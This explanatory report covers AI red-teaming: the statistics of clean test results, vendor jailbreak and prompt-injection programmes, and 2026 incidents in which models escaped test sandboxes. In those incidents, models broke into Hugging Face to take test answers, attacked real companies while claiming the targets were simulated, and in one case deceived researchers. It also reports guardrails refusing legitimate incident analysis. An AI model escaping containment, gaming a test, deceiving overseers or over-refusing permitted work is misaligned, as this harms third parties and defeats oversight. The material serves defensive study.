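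### What a clean result is worth

Suppose the bank's testers make 300 attempts on the copy and find no leaks. If each attempt has the same chance *p* of causing a leak, and the attempts are independent, the chance of a clean result is

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰.

If an assistant leaks in 1% of trials, the chance that 300 independent trials all come back clean is about 4.9%. Higher leak rates make a clean result even less likely, so testers who see one can rule out a rate above 1% with 95% confidence. They can't rule out rates much below 1%. As a rule of thumb, after *n* clean trials the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the exact requirement for 1% as 299 clean trials. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% takes about 3,000.

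A 0.1% chance may sound negligible, but over 1,000 attempts the chance of at least one leak is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

The 300-attempt test would miss this problem about 74% of the time, so the bank could easily pass its test and then have a leak within the first thousand attempts on the live system. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) warns more generally that a model that behaves well in a small trial may still fail when it handles billions of requests.

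Kaur also calculates how much a clean result should change someone's beliefs about the failure rate. After 520 clean trials, a rate of 0.5% is about 14 times more likely relative to a rate of 1% than it was before the test. For rates of 0.05% and 0.1%, the factor is only 1.3. A test of this size is therefore useful for finding common leaks but provides very little evidence that rare ones don't exist.

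All of this assumes that attempts are independent, which is rarely true in leak tests. Suppose testers send ten different wordings 30 times each. If every possible wording has a 0.1% chance of working on each try, they have a 26% chance of seeing at least one leak. If instead one wording in a thousand works every time and the rest never do, the average rate is still 0.1%, but the chance of finding a leak drops to about 1%, because the 300 tries amount to only ten independent ones.

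The assumption is even less accurate for an adaptive attacker, who reads each refusal and changes approach. Such an attacker may have a better chance on the fiftieth attempt than on the first. After one success, the attacker can reuse the method or share it, and the next thousand attempts may nearly all succeed. The 63% could then be far too low, though it could be far too high for ordinary employees who aren't trying to extract anything. *EvalSafetyGap* makes the related point that near-identical repeats, independent variations and adaptive attacks each produce a different curve of success against the number of attempts.

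The 50 models that resisted Serpa and colleagues show how little a failed attack can prove. In the last phase of the campaign, the agent and the researcher held about 2,700 conversations across 68 models, an average of only 40 per model, and got one more secret. Even if those conversations had been independent, 40 attempts without a leak would still be consistent with a leak rate of about 7%.

Studying which queries are most dangerous can improve the evidence. Jones and colleagues estimate the chance that each query produces the unwanted behaviour, and find that the highest chance they observe rises predictably as they try more queries. They used this pattern to forecast failures at up to 1,000 times the number of queries they had tested. Their examples were dangerous chemistry and power-seeking, so the bank would have to check that the method also works for leaks.

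Another way is to use better attackers and treat each team's whole campaign as one trial. In Kaur's illustration, a campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones. If it fails, the odds that the system is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. Getting the same evidence from fixed prompts would take about 4,400 of them when the failure rates being compared are 0.1% and 0.05%. But nobody knows a particular red team's success rates against safe and unsafe systems. The bank could estimate them by having the team attack several copies of the assistant, some with a known leak and some without, though planted leaks may be easier to find than ones nobody has noticed.

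## What organisations gain from such tests: practitioners' reports and programme results

The bank learns fairly little from a clean result, so most of a test's value has to come from the failures it finds and what the bank does about them. Several companies and public bodies have described what they gained from larger-scale testing. Many of these accounts come from companies that report on their own products and choose which results to publish.

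### Microsoft's 100 products

Microsoft set up its AI red team in 2018. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) presents eight lessons from more than 80 operations that the team ran between 2021 and October 2024. The products tested ranged from standalone models to complete applications. The team only looks for flaws, and each product's developers are responsible for fixing them.

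The paper describes five cases. In one, a model that accepts images usually refused typed requests for illegal content but often complied when the testers put the instructions in a picture. In another, the testers connected a jailbroken model to speech software and showed that the combination could run a spoken scam from start to finish. In two others, they looked at how a chatbot responds to users in distress and at gender stereotypes in generated images.

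Only the fifth case includes a description of the repair, and the flaw was unrelated to the model's behaviour. A video application relied on an outdated component that could have let an attacker reach internal systems. Its developers updated the component and cut it off from the network. A conventional security check might well have caught the flaw too, but a test that only sent harmful questions to the model would have missed it.

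Most of the eight lessons rest on cases like these. One case is enough to support some of them, such as the lesson that testing a model by itself can miss flaws in the software around it, but others need numbers that the paper doesn't give. Bullwinkel and colleagues write that simple, hand-written attacks often work as well as attacks computed from a model's internals. This is plausible, since outsiders rarely have access to the internals, but the paper reports no success rates for either kind. Bullwinkel and colleagues also say that automation changed how they work. Their free tool, PyRIT, generates attacks and scores replies, and it can use an uncensored version of a powerful model as the attacker. It presumably helped, but they don't say how many more flaws they found with it, or how many of the team's findings led to a repair.

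Microsoft alternated rounds of attacking and repairing its small Phi-3 models until they withstood a wide range of attacks. Bullwinkel and colleagues don't expect such work ever to be finished. They aim to make an attack cost more than it is worth to the attacker. This goal is more modest than security, and outsiders can check it by measuring the cost. In May 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, announced a partnership with Microsoft that includes testing safeguards.

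### Paying people to break a filter

Anthropic's programme for its Constitutional Classifiers came closer to measuring that cost. These classifiers filter the inputs and outputs of Claude models. Anthropic trains them from a written list of what is allowed and what isn't, and the version in the programme focused on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes how Anthropic recruited red-teamers through HackerOne, which runs bug bounties (rewards for reporting security flaws). They had to find a universal jailbreak, meaning a single approach that would get detailed answers to all ten target questions. About 183 people took part over two months, for a reward of up to $15,000, and none succeeded. Anthropic estimates that they spent 4,720 hours in total (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417), or roughly 26 hours per person. It checked its estimation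 method with a survey of active participants.

This is much better evidence than a clean result from a few hundred fixed prompts, but it has two limits. First, somebody who expected to gain far more than $15,000 from a jailbreak might persist for much longer than 26 hours. Second, the version tested in the programme refused too many harmless questions for everyday use. Anthropic then built a more practical version, which increased refusals of ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points, but the 4,720 hours of testing are not direct evidence about that version.

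In February 2025, Anthropic opened a public jailbreaking challenge with eight levels. Within about a week, four people had passed all of them, one with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid out $55,000. Such a result is useful to a developer because it learns about attacks from people it pays rather than from a customer's misuse.

A later programme, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), used eight questions and counted an answer as a success if it scored at least half as much for detail as the answer from a model without safeguards. This rule excludes vague replies, though half the detail could be nearly useless for one question and enough for another. Anthropic left people out of its attack total if the filters refused 5% or less of their messages, because some of them might have joined for the free access. The newer filters refused about 0.05% of ordinary traffic.

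The following month, AISI published an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Even a well-paid bounty programme tests a filter only against the methods known at the time.

### Turning attacks into training data

OpenAI relies more on automation. For GPT-5.6, it used over 700,000 GPU hours on an automated search for universal jailbreaks. When someone reports a jailbreak, the company reproduces it, tries to fix it and tests again. It also uses an automated red-teamer to test its models and trains them on the resulting attacks to improve them.

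OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives an idea of the benefit. Indirect prompt injections failed 96.23% of the time against the previous model and 99.79% of the time against Astra, so successful injections became about 18 times rarer. These are OpenAI's own figures, and the attacks came from the same automated approach that OpenAI used in training, so an attacker with different methods might do better.

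OpenAI's fixed set of jailbreaks also favours new models over old ones, because it consists of prompts that attacking models wrote to beat earlier GPT models. The earlier models therefore do badly on it, as OpenAI itself says. OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacker that it hadn't used for training. This is a sensible precaution against a model that has only learned one attacker's patterns, but it doesn't remove the bias against the older models.

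### How long it takes experts to break in

AISI doesn't sell models, which makes its figures a useful check on the developers'. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, AISI says it found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, and that the jailbroken systems' answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. The time needed to find the jailbreaks changed. The institute's red-team lead gave more figures in a talk that month, *State of Jailbreaks*, and The Decoder reported a result for GPT-5.5 in spring 2026.

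| System | Type of request | Experts' time to a universal jailbreak | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier of two leading systems, 2024–25 | Biological misuse | 10 minutes | AISI |
| Later of the two, released six months afterwards | Biological misuse | Over 7 hours | AISI |
| One unnamed model | Biological misuse | About 5 hours | *State of Jailbreaks* |
| The same unnamed model | Other harms | About 10 minutes | *State of Jailbreaks* |
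| GPT-5.5 | Cyber misuse | 6 hours | The Decoder |

The often-quoted fortyfold improvement comes from the first two rows, which compare only two systems. Testers broke the first with a trick that was already public but needed a new one for the second. If they had not known the public trick, the first system might have lasted longer, and the improvement would look smaller. The middle rows are more useful to a buyer because they show that a developer can protect one subject well and leave another almost unprotected in the same model.

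The hours spent on an attack also don't measure everything it requires. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes the red team using its own algorithm to send a system thousands of automated prompts. An amateur with six hours and no such software would probably fail.

Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that more capable models may be easier to jailbreak because they are better at following instructions. AISI compared models' scores on a science exam with their resistance to attacks from the Gray Swan contest and found almost no relationship (an R² of 0.097). It concludes that protection depends mostly on how much a developer invests in it. This fits FAR.AI's comparison from July 2026, in which two of the four models withstood the attacks and the other two, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, cost less than $300 each to jailbreak.

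Although seven hours may not sound like much protection, AISI argues that strong safeguards on the most capable models still delay when a dangerous ability becomes cheap and widely available, giving others time to prepare. That seems right as long as the delay is real, which depends on whether comparable open-weight models are already available.

### Tests that changed a release

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that the company confirmed the model had fallen short on safety. Reuters reported that OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had missed the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Citing The Wall Street Journal, Gangwar (2026) adds in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1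 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the model had tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks.

OpenAI clearly gave up a planned product because of tests. But those tests were about the model's own conduct, so the decision is little evidence of whether jailbreak tests change anything. OpenAI also released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, so it gave up less than the headlines suggested.

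That successor is a better example for guardrails. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, tested several versions of it with different safeguard layers switched off. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) says that an early version without the outer biological filters rarely refused one set of dangerous requests. SecureBio delivered preliminary findings on 30 October, four days after getting access. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request in the set.

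Every version with the full safeguards had always refused these requests, so a test of the finished product would have found nothing wrong. Customers would have received a model that relied almost entirely on its outer filters to block such requests. SecureBio found the problem only because OpenAI gave it a deliberately weakened version, and it could confirm the repair because OpenAI let it test again.

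After AISI reported its universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5, OpenAI updated the safeguards several times, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked. CybersecAsia reports that the successor, GPT-5.6, had additional detection systems. Its Sol version was one of the two models whose safeguards held in FAR.AI's test. Testing probably contributed to that result, though OpenAI changed much else between the two models.

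CybersecAsia also reports that shortly after Claude Fable 5 came out, Amazon researchers found a jailbreak. In response, the US Commerce Department imposed export controls, and the model went offline worldwide for a while. Anthropic brought it back with an updated filter that the company says blocks that exploit more than 99% of the time. The figure covers only that exploit, and variations on it may get through more often.

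A worrying result doesn't always stop a release. Before GPT-6 Astra came out in September, AISI tested it in simulations with its cybersecurity filters off. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model carried out unauthorised attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models. By contrast, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra went after forbidden targets in none of OpenAI's simulated tests, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 56%. The scenarios differed, so both results may be accurate, but anyone who had read only OpenAI's would have thought the question more settled than it was. Some recent models also show signs of suspecting that they are in a test, which OpenAI's system card lists among the limits of its alignment results.

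### Whether red-teaming is theatre

The disagreement over Astra is consistent with the findings of *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), in which Feffer, Sinha and colleagues surveyed recent industry exercises and the research literature. Policymakers and companies kept citing red-teaming as a way to make AI safe, yet it remained unclear what the word covered, what role it could play in regulation and how it related to the older practice in computer security. Feffer and colleagues accept that red-teaming can be valuable, including behind closed doors, but they object to presenting it as a cure for every risk. They say this verges on "security theater", meaning measures that reassure people without making them much safer. They propose a list of questions to guide future exercises.

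Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge this scepticism and try to answer some of it. They define what testers should record in each exercise: the system, the person whose behaviour they imitate, their methods, the weakness and the resulting harm. They also separate red-teaming, which looks for unfamiliar failures in a particular product, from benchmarks, which compare models on a common set of questions. This answers the complaint about loose definitions fairly well, but the paper doesn't establish that red-teaming makes products safer, because it has no comparison group.

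The SecureBio case is a stronger reply because it includes a specific failure, a change and a second test. The bank could hold its own programme to the same standard by deciding beforehand which results would delay a launch and by having the people who found a flaw check the repair. If no result could change the launch date, the exercise is close to what Feffer and colleagues call security theatre.

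None of these reports compares organisations that test with similar ones that don't. AISI's finding about investment comes closest, but it counts the effort spent on building, testing and deploying defences together. A developer that pays for extensive red-teaming can usually also afford better filters and more staff to watch for misuse, so its models might be harder to break even if the red-teaming contributed nothing.

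A company with as many products as Microsoft could learn more about whether red-teaming works. If its red team can't test everything at once, the company could test products of similar risk in random order, then compare the flaws that users and outsiders report in the tested products with those they report in the products still waiting. The riskiest products would still have to go first, and few companies would want to publish the result, but even from a private comparison the company could learn whether its testers are worth what it spends on them.

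### When guardrails get in the defenders' way

Refusals can also hinder the people who protect systems. In July 2026, OpenAI models that had escaped a test environment broke into part of the model-hosting site Hugging Face. Its staff wanted to use AI models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 actions by the intruder, but the log was full of real attack commands. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the commercial models it tried first blocked the requests because their guardrails couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026) identifies those models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable.

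Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own computers. Hugging Face says the analysis took hours instead of the usual days. The log also included references to stolen passwords and keys, and none of this data left Hugging Face's systems during the analysis.

This is one company's account, and Hugging Face has a commercial interest in open-weight models, but it is still good evidence that guardrails can block legitimate work when it is most urgent. It is weaker evidence for using uncensored models, because Hugging Face used Z.ai's own release and doesn't mention removing any refusals. An ordinary open-weight model without a provider's filters was apparently permissive enough.

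When Hugging Face complained that usage policies bound its investigators but not the attacker, it didn't know whose models had attacked it. OpenAI has since said, based on later tests, that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the incident. If so, guardrails obstructed the response to the attack but would also have stopped the attack itself, which may support Hugging Face's statement that this is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

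The main alternative is vetted access, in which a provider relaxes some guardrails for defenders whose identity and purpose it has checked. OpenAI plans to do this for Astra through its Daybreak Blue programme, after an initial period with a small group of testers. The company admits that its standard safeguards will sometimes slow or stop legitimate defensive work. Vetted defenders can use a more capable model than they could run themselves, and the provider can still watch for abuse. An open-weight model gives the same help to anyone who downloads it, including attackers.

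But a company can't wait for approval while an intruder is moving through its network, and even with approval, it would be sending stolen passwords outside its own computers. For planned work, such as searching its software for flaws, the bank would probably do better with vetted access to the strongest model it can get. For emergencies, Hugging Face's advice to have a capable self-hosted model checked and ready makes more sense. The bank could rehearse by giving both models the logs of an old attack and noting which one refuses and how much the other misses.

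## When tests reached other people's systems: case reports from 2026

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 began as a test of how well OpenAI's models could break into computer systems. OpenAI had weakened the models' guardrails so that refusals wouldn't lower the score. Within two weeks of OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic and AISI reported that models in their tests had also acted on real systems outside the exercise. In October, the security start-up Cathedral used AI agents to get into Anthropic's business software, and the two companies disagreed about whether Cathedral had kept to the rules.

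### OpenAI's models at Hugging Face

OpenAI (2026) ran the test itself, in its own research environment. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable prototype that the company never meant to release. OpenAI had made them less likely to refuse hacking tasks and switched off the filters that normally stop customers from using its models for serious cyberattacks. It relied instead on isolating the models, which could install software through an internal service but had no direct access to the internet.

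The isolation had a flaw that OpenAI didn't know about. The models found it, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's production systems, where they took the answers to the test they were supposed to be solving. They also used accounts on four other services. OpenAI says all the evidence suggests that the models were fixated on solving the test, which is consistent with their taking the answers.

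Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion. OpenAI's security team had separately noticed unusual activity, but according to The Decoder, OpenAI didn't realise its own models were responsible until at least a week after the first problematic behaviour. By then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI.

OpenAI shut down the prototype. It also tightened the controls on its research systems, accepting that this would slow research. In late August, it described further changes, including more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and more computing power to monitor the models' reasoning. The same day, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, published their own report on the models' behaviour.

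### Anthropic's tests with Irregular

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, covers 141,006 test runs in which a Claude model could have reached the internet. In six of them, a model broke into a real organisation's systems. Four of the six break-ins were at the same organisation, so three organisations were affected.

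Anthropic had authorised the tests as part of its routine checks on what its models can do. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, supplied the environment, in which the models played capture-the-flag games. Because Anthropic wanted to measure the models' underlying ability, Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model ran without the filters and monitoring it puts around its released models.

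The models kept their safety training, so they weren't helpful-only models. That training didn't prevent the attacks, perhaps because the task looked legitimate. The models had been told to break into a fictional company in a simulation, and that they had no internet access. But a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the connection open, and neither company noticed.

Opus 4.7 caused the most serious damage. Its fictional target had the same name as a real company's website, and the model took login details from that company and got into a database containing several hundred rows of live data. In the second incident, malware from Mythos 5 ran on 15 outside systems, and the model entered a security company's infrastructure. The research model broke into one company's application.

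Anthropic started its review on 23 July and stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day. It notified Irregular and the three organisations on 27 July, although it couldn't reach one of them at first. The other two hadn't detected anything. The earliest attack was in April, so at least one organisation had gone about three months without a warning. In Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), a spokesperson for Irregular praised Anthropic's transparency and said Irregular's own investigation was still under way.

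### Anthropic's correction in September

On 9 September, Anthropic revised its count and its explanation. While gathering records for METR, its staff had found test runs that the first search missed. One of these runs contained a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems. That made seven runs in total. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records, many of them unrelated to cybersecurity, and found no other case of similar or greater severity.

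In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment. Its main reason was that the models had written that they were in a simulation. It now says it shouldn't have based such strong claims about the models' beliefs on what they wrote.

To check, Anthropic's researchers restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the incident and changed the evidence it saw. Making it clearer that the outside systems were real had little effect on the model's behavior. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic attributes the incidents partly to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and partly to recklessness.

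The new analysis also made the research model look worse. In July, Anthropic had pointed out that this model, its most recent, stopped when it identified its target as real. But it kept attacking in most of the reruns, so it may have stopped the first time by luck.

Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model became much less likely to continue. Written instructions that defined the scope of the test might therefore have prevented the worst of the damage. They would probably have been less effective with Mythos 5, which found reasons to continue despite good evidence that it should stop.

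In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer models Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Before every harmful action, the newer models stated that their environment was simulated. They were right, so the 30% rate may be weak evidence of how they would behave on the real internet.

Anthropic has also signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation of all four incidents. METR gets access to the records and to employees, initially for eight weeks.

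### New rules for the testers

In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published between the two accounts, Anthropic concedes that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and briefly paused its own. It then added a live monitor to its internal tests. If a model aggressively probes the boundary of its environment or unexpectedly gets internet access, the monitor blocks the action, ends the run and alerts a person.

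Outside organisations that test unreleased models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards now have to commit to a set of practices. They should verify that the test environment is isolated before every evaluation and monitor the run live. They should also confirm that the exercise can be solved, since a model that can't reach its target is more likely to look for another target.

Every prompt should state which systems and actions are allowed, and it should give limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than descriptions ("You do not have internet access"). If the configuration is wrong, an instruction still applies, but a description becomes false and gives the model a reason to think that the systems it finds aren't real.

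Anthropic also tested whether its new monitors would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. The live monitors caught them reliably, but those that read a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's argument that everything was simulated misled them too. Testers who monitor only a model's explanations could make the same mistake, so they should also monitor which outside systems it contacts.

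### Two more incidents at outside testers

On 4 August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed two further incidents, both in tests by outside partners. One happened in the same Irregular environment that Anthropic had used. As in Anthropic's tests, the models had been told that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access, and a fictional target shared its name with a real site. One of OpenAI's models broke into that site. Irregular paused the tests and added safeguards. It hasn't found any impact beyond the site's data.

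AISI had left the internet connection open so that the models could download tools, as a human attacker would. It also switched off their cybersecurity filters. The instructions listed the simulated networks that the models could attack and several systems that were off limits, but didn't specify what the models could use the internet for.

AISI identified 19 events in which models went beyond the scope of its tests. In two of them, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to use outside accounts and services without authorisation, and one of these attempts failed. OpenAI attributes the other 17 to another lab's models without naming the lab, though Anthropic has confirmed that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in AISI's tests.

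AISI's security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the evaluation began, and its staff contained the activity within about an hour. OpenAI has since promised to review when a test has to stop and how it agrees with its testers on scope, internet access and lowered safeguards.

### Cathedral and Anthropic

In the third case, people deliberately chose the target, Anthropic. Former staff of the US Department of Government Efficiency founded Cathedral, which sells AI security tools to companies and government agencies. Chowdhary (2026) reports in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* that Cathedral's agents found ways into Anthropic's sales, personnel and IT systems through other companies' software. They reached salary details, meeting transcripts and internal messages about Anthropic's advanced models.

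Chowdhary writes that the test took place under Anthropic's vulnerability disclosure programme, which lets outsiders test its systems and report what they find. According to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese account of reporting by The Washington Post, Anthropic says that Cathedral didn't fully follow its bug bounty rules, didn't disclose everything it had done inside the systems and exaggerated what the findings meant for national security. In the same account, Cathedral says that it followed best practice in security research and kept its access to data to the absolute minimum.

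These reports don't identify the rules Anthropic has in mind or the activity it says Cathedral left out, so outsiders can't judge who is right. They also omit which model ran Cathedral's agents and whether anyone had reduced its safeguards. Claude's guardrails weren't involved on Anthropic's side, because the entry point was ordinary business software.

Anthropic says the systems held some business contact details of customers and partners, and basic account records. The agents didn't reach customers' conversations with Claude, source code or model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Anthropic says its monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. It informed federal officials and disabled the affected software until the vendors confirmed they had fixed it.

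The companies also describe the effort differently. Cathedral says the hack took under 12 hours. According to Tangermann (2026), in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*, Anthropic told the Post that Cathedral had first spent days trying and failing to break into Anthropic's own software. Both accounts can be true if the 12 hours cover only the route that worked. The figure would then fairly measure how exposed the business software was, but not how hard Anthropic as a whole is to attack.

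Both sides have an interest in how the story is told, since Cathedral sells protection against attacks like this one and Anthropic has an obvious reason to play down a breach. Alex Stamos, chief information security officer of the AI company Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's draft report at the Post's invitation. According to 凤凰网, he thought the researchers had found a significant problem and that Anthropic could have managed its outside software better. His view supports Cathedral on the importance of the flaw, but it doesn't settle whether Cathedral followed the rules in finding it.

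### What permission covers

OpenAI and Anthropic could authorize their models to attack test environments built for the purpose, but not the systems of Hugging Face or of a company that happened to share a name with a fictional target. Whether the model thought the target was simulated matters for fixing the model, but the people whose data it took were affected either way.

The Cathedral case raises a similar problem even if Cathedral followed every rule. Anthropic can invite people to test its own systems, but a vendor's software also serves the vendor's other customers. Cathedral says it notified the vendors whose flaws it had used, but notice isn't prior agreement. The bank would face this problem if the test copy of its assistant were still connected to an outside payment service. The bank's permission to attack the copy wouldn't allow its red team to send the results to the payment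 company.

Containment has to be stronger when the other guardrails are off. Anthropic says the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the attacks it disclosed in July, and OpenAI has said much the same about the attack on Hugging Face. Removing those safeguards left isolation as the main protection for everyone outside the test. It seems reasonable to require that somebody check the isolation before a company lowers its safeguards, and a contractor's assurance shouldn't count as a check.

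The right check depends on the test. Trying to reach the internet from inside Irregular's environment would have revealed the open connection in minutes, but that check wouldn't have revealed the flaw in OpenAI's isolation, which took a capable attacker to find. Anthropic now asks testers to have the model look for weaknesses in its own environment, under close human supervision, before the evaluation starts. AISI's connection was open by design, so safety depended on clear limits and on how quickly someone could stop a run.

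### How often this happens

Anthropic's July figures give a rate of one harmful run in about 23,500, but this is a poor estimate of the risk. The 141,006 runs were those in which a model could have obtained internet access, and the connection may actually have been open in far fewer. If it was open in only 600, for example, the rate among those would be 1%. The later total of seven in 481 million records gives a rate of one in about 69 million, but many of those records came from tasks unrelated to hacking.

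The incidents also aren't independent. Willison (2026) was right to write on the day of Anthropic's disclosure that this was "turning into something of a pattern", but all four of Anthropic's incidents and one of OpenAI's involved environments from the same testing company. Neither developer names the organisation behind the matching website, so adding their counts might include the same victim twice.

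There are other reasons to think the known total is too low. Anthropic's first search missed an incident, two of its victims hadn't noticed anything, and it searched only because of OpenAI's public disclosure. Other developers may not have looked, or may have found incidents and not reported them. Cathedral's test doesn't help estimate the total, because its agents attacked the company that people had told them to attack.

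The disclosures therefore give a minimum number of incidents but no usable rate. Estimating a rate would require all developers, including those with no incidents to report, to publish how many tests they run with lowered safeguards, in how many of those the model could really reach outside systems, and how often the model attacked them.

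## What the law and company rules allow

Much of the law on testing AI systems depends on who has agreed to what. Good intentions protect testers less than many expect, and for some kinds of illegal output, even the system owner's agreement doesn't make the test legal.

### What makes a test authorised

Authorisation starts with consent from someone entitled to give it. The teaching text *LLM Security* tells students to test only systems that they own or have explicit permission to test, and it classes probing someone else's live model as unauthorised. Inside a company, it isn't always obvious who can give permission. A manager at the bank may use the assistant every day but have no right to let people attack it. The bank's head of security can consent only on the bank's behalf, so if the assistant runs on a rented model, the bank can't waive the model developer's terms.

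The consent should come with a written scope that includes the dates of the test. The testers can show it to the bank's monitoring staff if the staff mistake them for criminals. When the attacker is a language model, the scope should also cover where that model runs. A red team that sends the assistant's replies to an uncensored model on another company's servers may be passing on confidential data, even if it has permission for the attack.

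Permission to test for leaks also doesn't cover keeping the leaked data. A tester who finds a real customer's record should keep only enough to prove the fault, and delete even that once the bank has confirmed it. The bank may then have to decide whether to notify the customer. HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* warns that some privacy laws leave it unclear what counts as a reportable data breach, and suggests that a written statement authorising the research may help to distinguish a test from a breach. Testers can avoid most of these problems by using planted secrets instead of real customer data.

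Testers have a duty to report what they find to the owner and to allow time for a repair before they publish. Sometimes testers and vendors must also report their own incidents to the companies affected. In a comment on Anthropic's incidents, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler advises companies to check whether their contracts with model providers and testing vendors require notice when an incident in the vendor's environment reaches their own systems. Such a clause would help the bank if a supplier's test went wrong, but not a company that merely shares a name with a fictional target, which probably has no contract with anyone involved.

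### Whose permission a tester needs

| What the tester attacks | Whose permission the tester needs | What the permission doesn't cover |
|---|---|---|
| An open-weight model on the tester's own computer | Nobody's for access, though the model's licence may restrict its use | Illegal output, or attacks on other people's systems |
| An employer's assistant | Someone at the employer with authority over the system, and any supplier whose systems or terms the test affects | Real customers' data, unless the scope includes it |
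| A vendor's service, through an ordinary account | The vendor, through its terms or a separate agreement | Anything the terms forbid, often including jailbreaks |
| A system in a bounty programme | The company that runs the programme, through its published rules | Systems and methods outside the scope, and other companies' software |
| A stranger's chatbot | The owner, in advance | Everything except ordinary use, until the owner agrees |

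Hacking laws hardly apply to practising on Basileak at home, because nobody else's computer is involved. The bank's public assistant, however, belongs to the bank. A customer who notices a leak while asking about a mortgage can report it, but would need the bank's permission to go back and test the assistant with fifty variations to see what else it leaks.

The dispute between Cathedral and Anthropic was partly about whether Cathedral had followed the rules of Anthropic's bounty programme. Testers whose attack goes through another company's software would therefore do well to ask first, even if they believe the rules allow it.

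### Hacking and copyright law in the United States

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US hacking law, makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation or to exceed authorised access, and it allows some victims to sue. The Supreme Court narrowed the law in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had searched a police database for a licence plate in exchange for money. This broke the department's rules, but his login entitled him to see the record, so the Court decided six to three that he had not exceeded his access. Under the ruling, people exceed their access when they obtain information from areas of a computer that are off limits to them, such as particular files or databases.

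After this ruling, it is harder to argue that breaking a chatbot's terms of service is a federal crime by itself. Much like Van Buren, a person with a valid account who gets a chatbot to write a scam email has used a service they were allowed to use for a purpose the owner forbids. Sending the email would be a crime under other laws. A person who gets another customer's balance out of a bank's assistant is in a much weaker position, because they weren't allowed to access that record.

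Many jailbreaks fall between these two examples. The Supreme Court left open whether a limit on access has to be technical, or whether a contract or policy can also set one. Trained refusals fit neither description well, because they are part of the software but only make some replies less likely, and they don't specify who may see what. No court appears to have decided whether getting past them counts as unauthorised access, but companies have started to bring related claims. In 2025, the medical AI company OpenEvidence sued its competitor Pathway Medical, alleging that Pathway had used prompt injection to extract OpenEvidence's system prompt. Until a judge rules on such a claim, a careful tester has to assume that it might succeed.

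Testers have some protection from prosecution. The US Justice Department announced in 2022 that it would no longer bring charges under the act for good-faith security research, according to CyberScoop. This removes much of the danger for someone who finds a leak and reports it. But the policy doesn't bind state prosecutors or stop a company from suing, and a later administration could withdraw it. It was also written to cover security flaws, and it is unclear whether a jailbreak that produces only harmful text counts as one.

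Researchers have tried to get clearer protection through copyright law. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act bans getting around technical measures that protect copyrighted works, including software. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions on the advice of the US Copyright Office. In October 2024, the Librarian refused researchers' request for an exemption to test AI models for bias and other harmful output. The Copyright Office accepted that the research was important but found that the obstacles came mainly from companies' control over their own platforms, which an exemption wouldn't change. A company could still have closed a researcher's account, for example.

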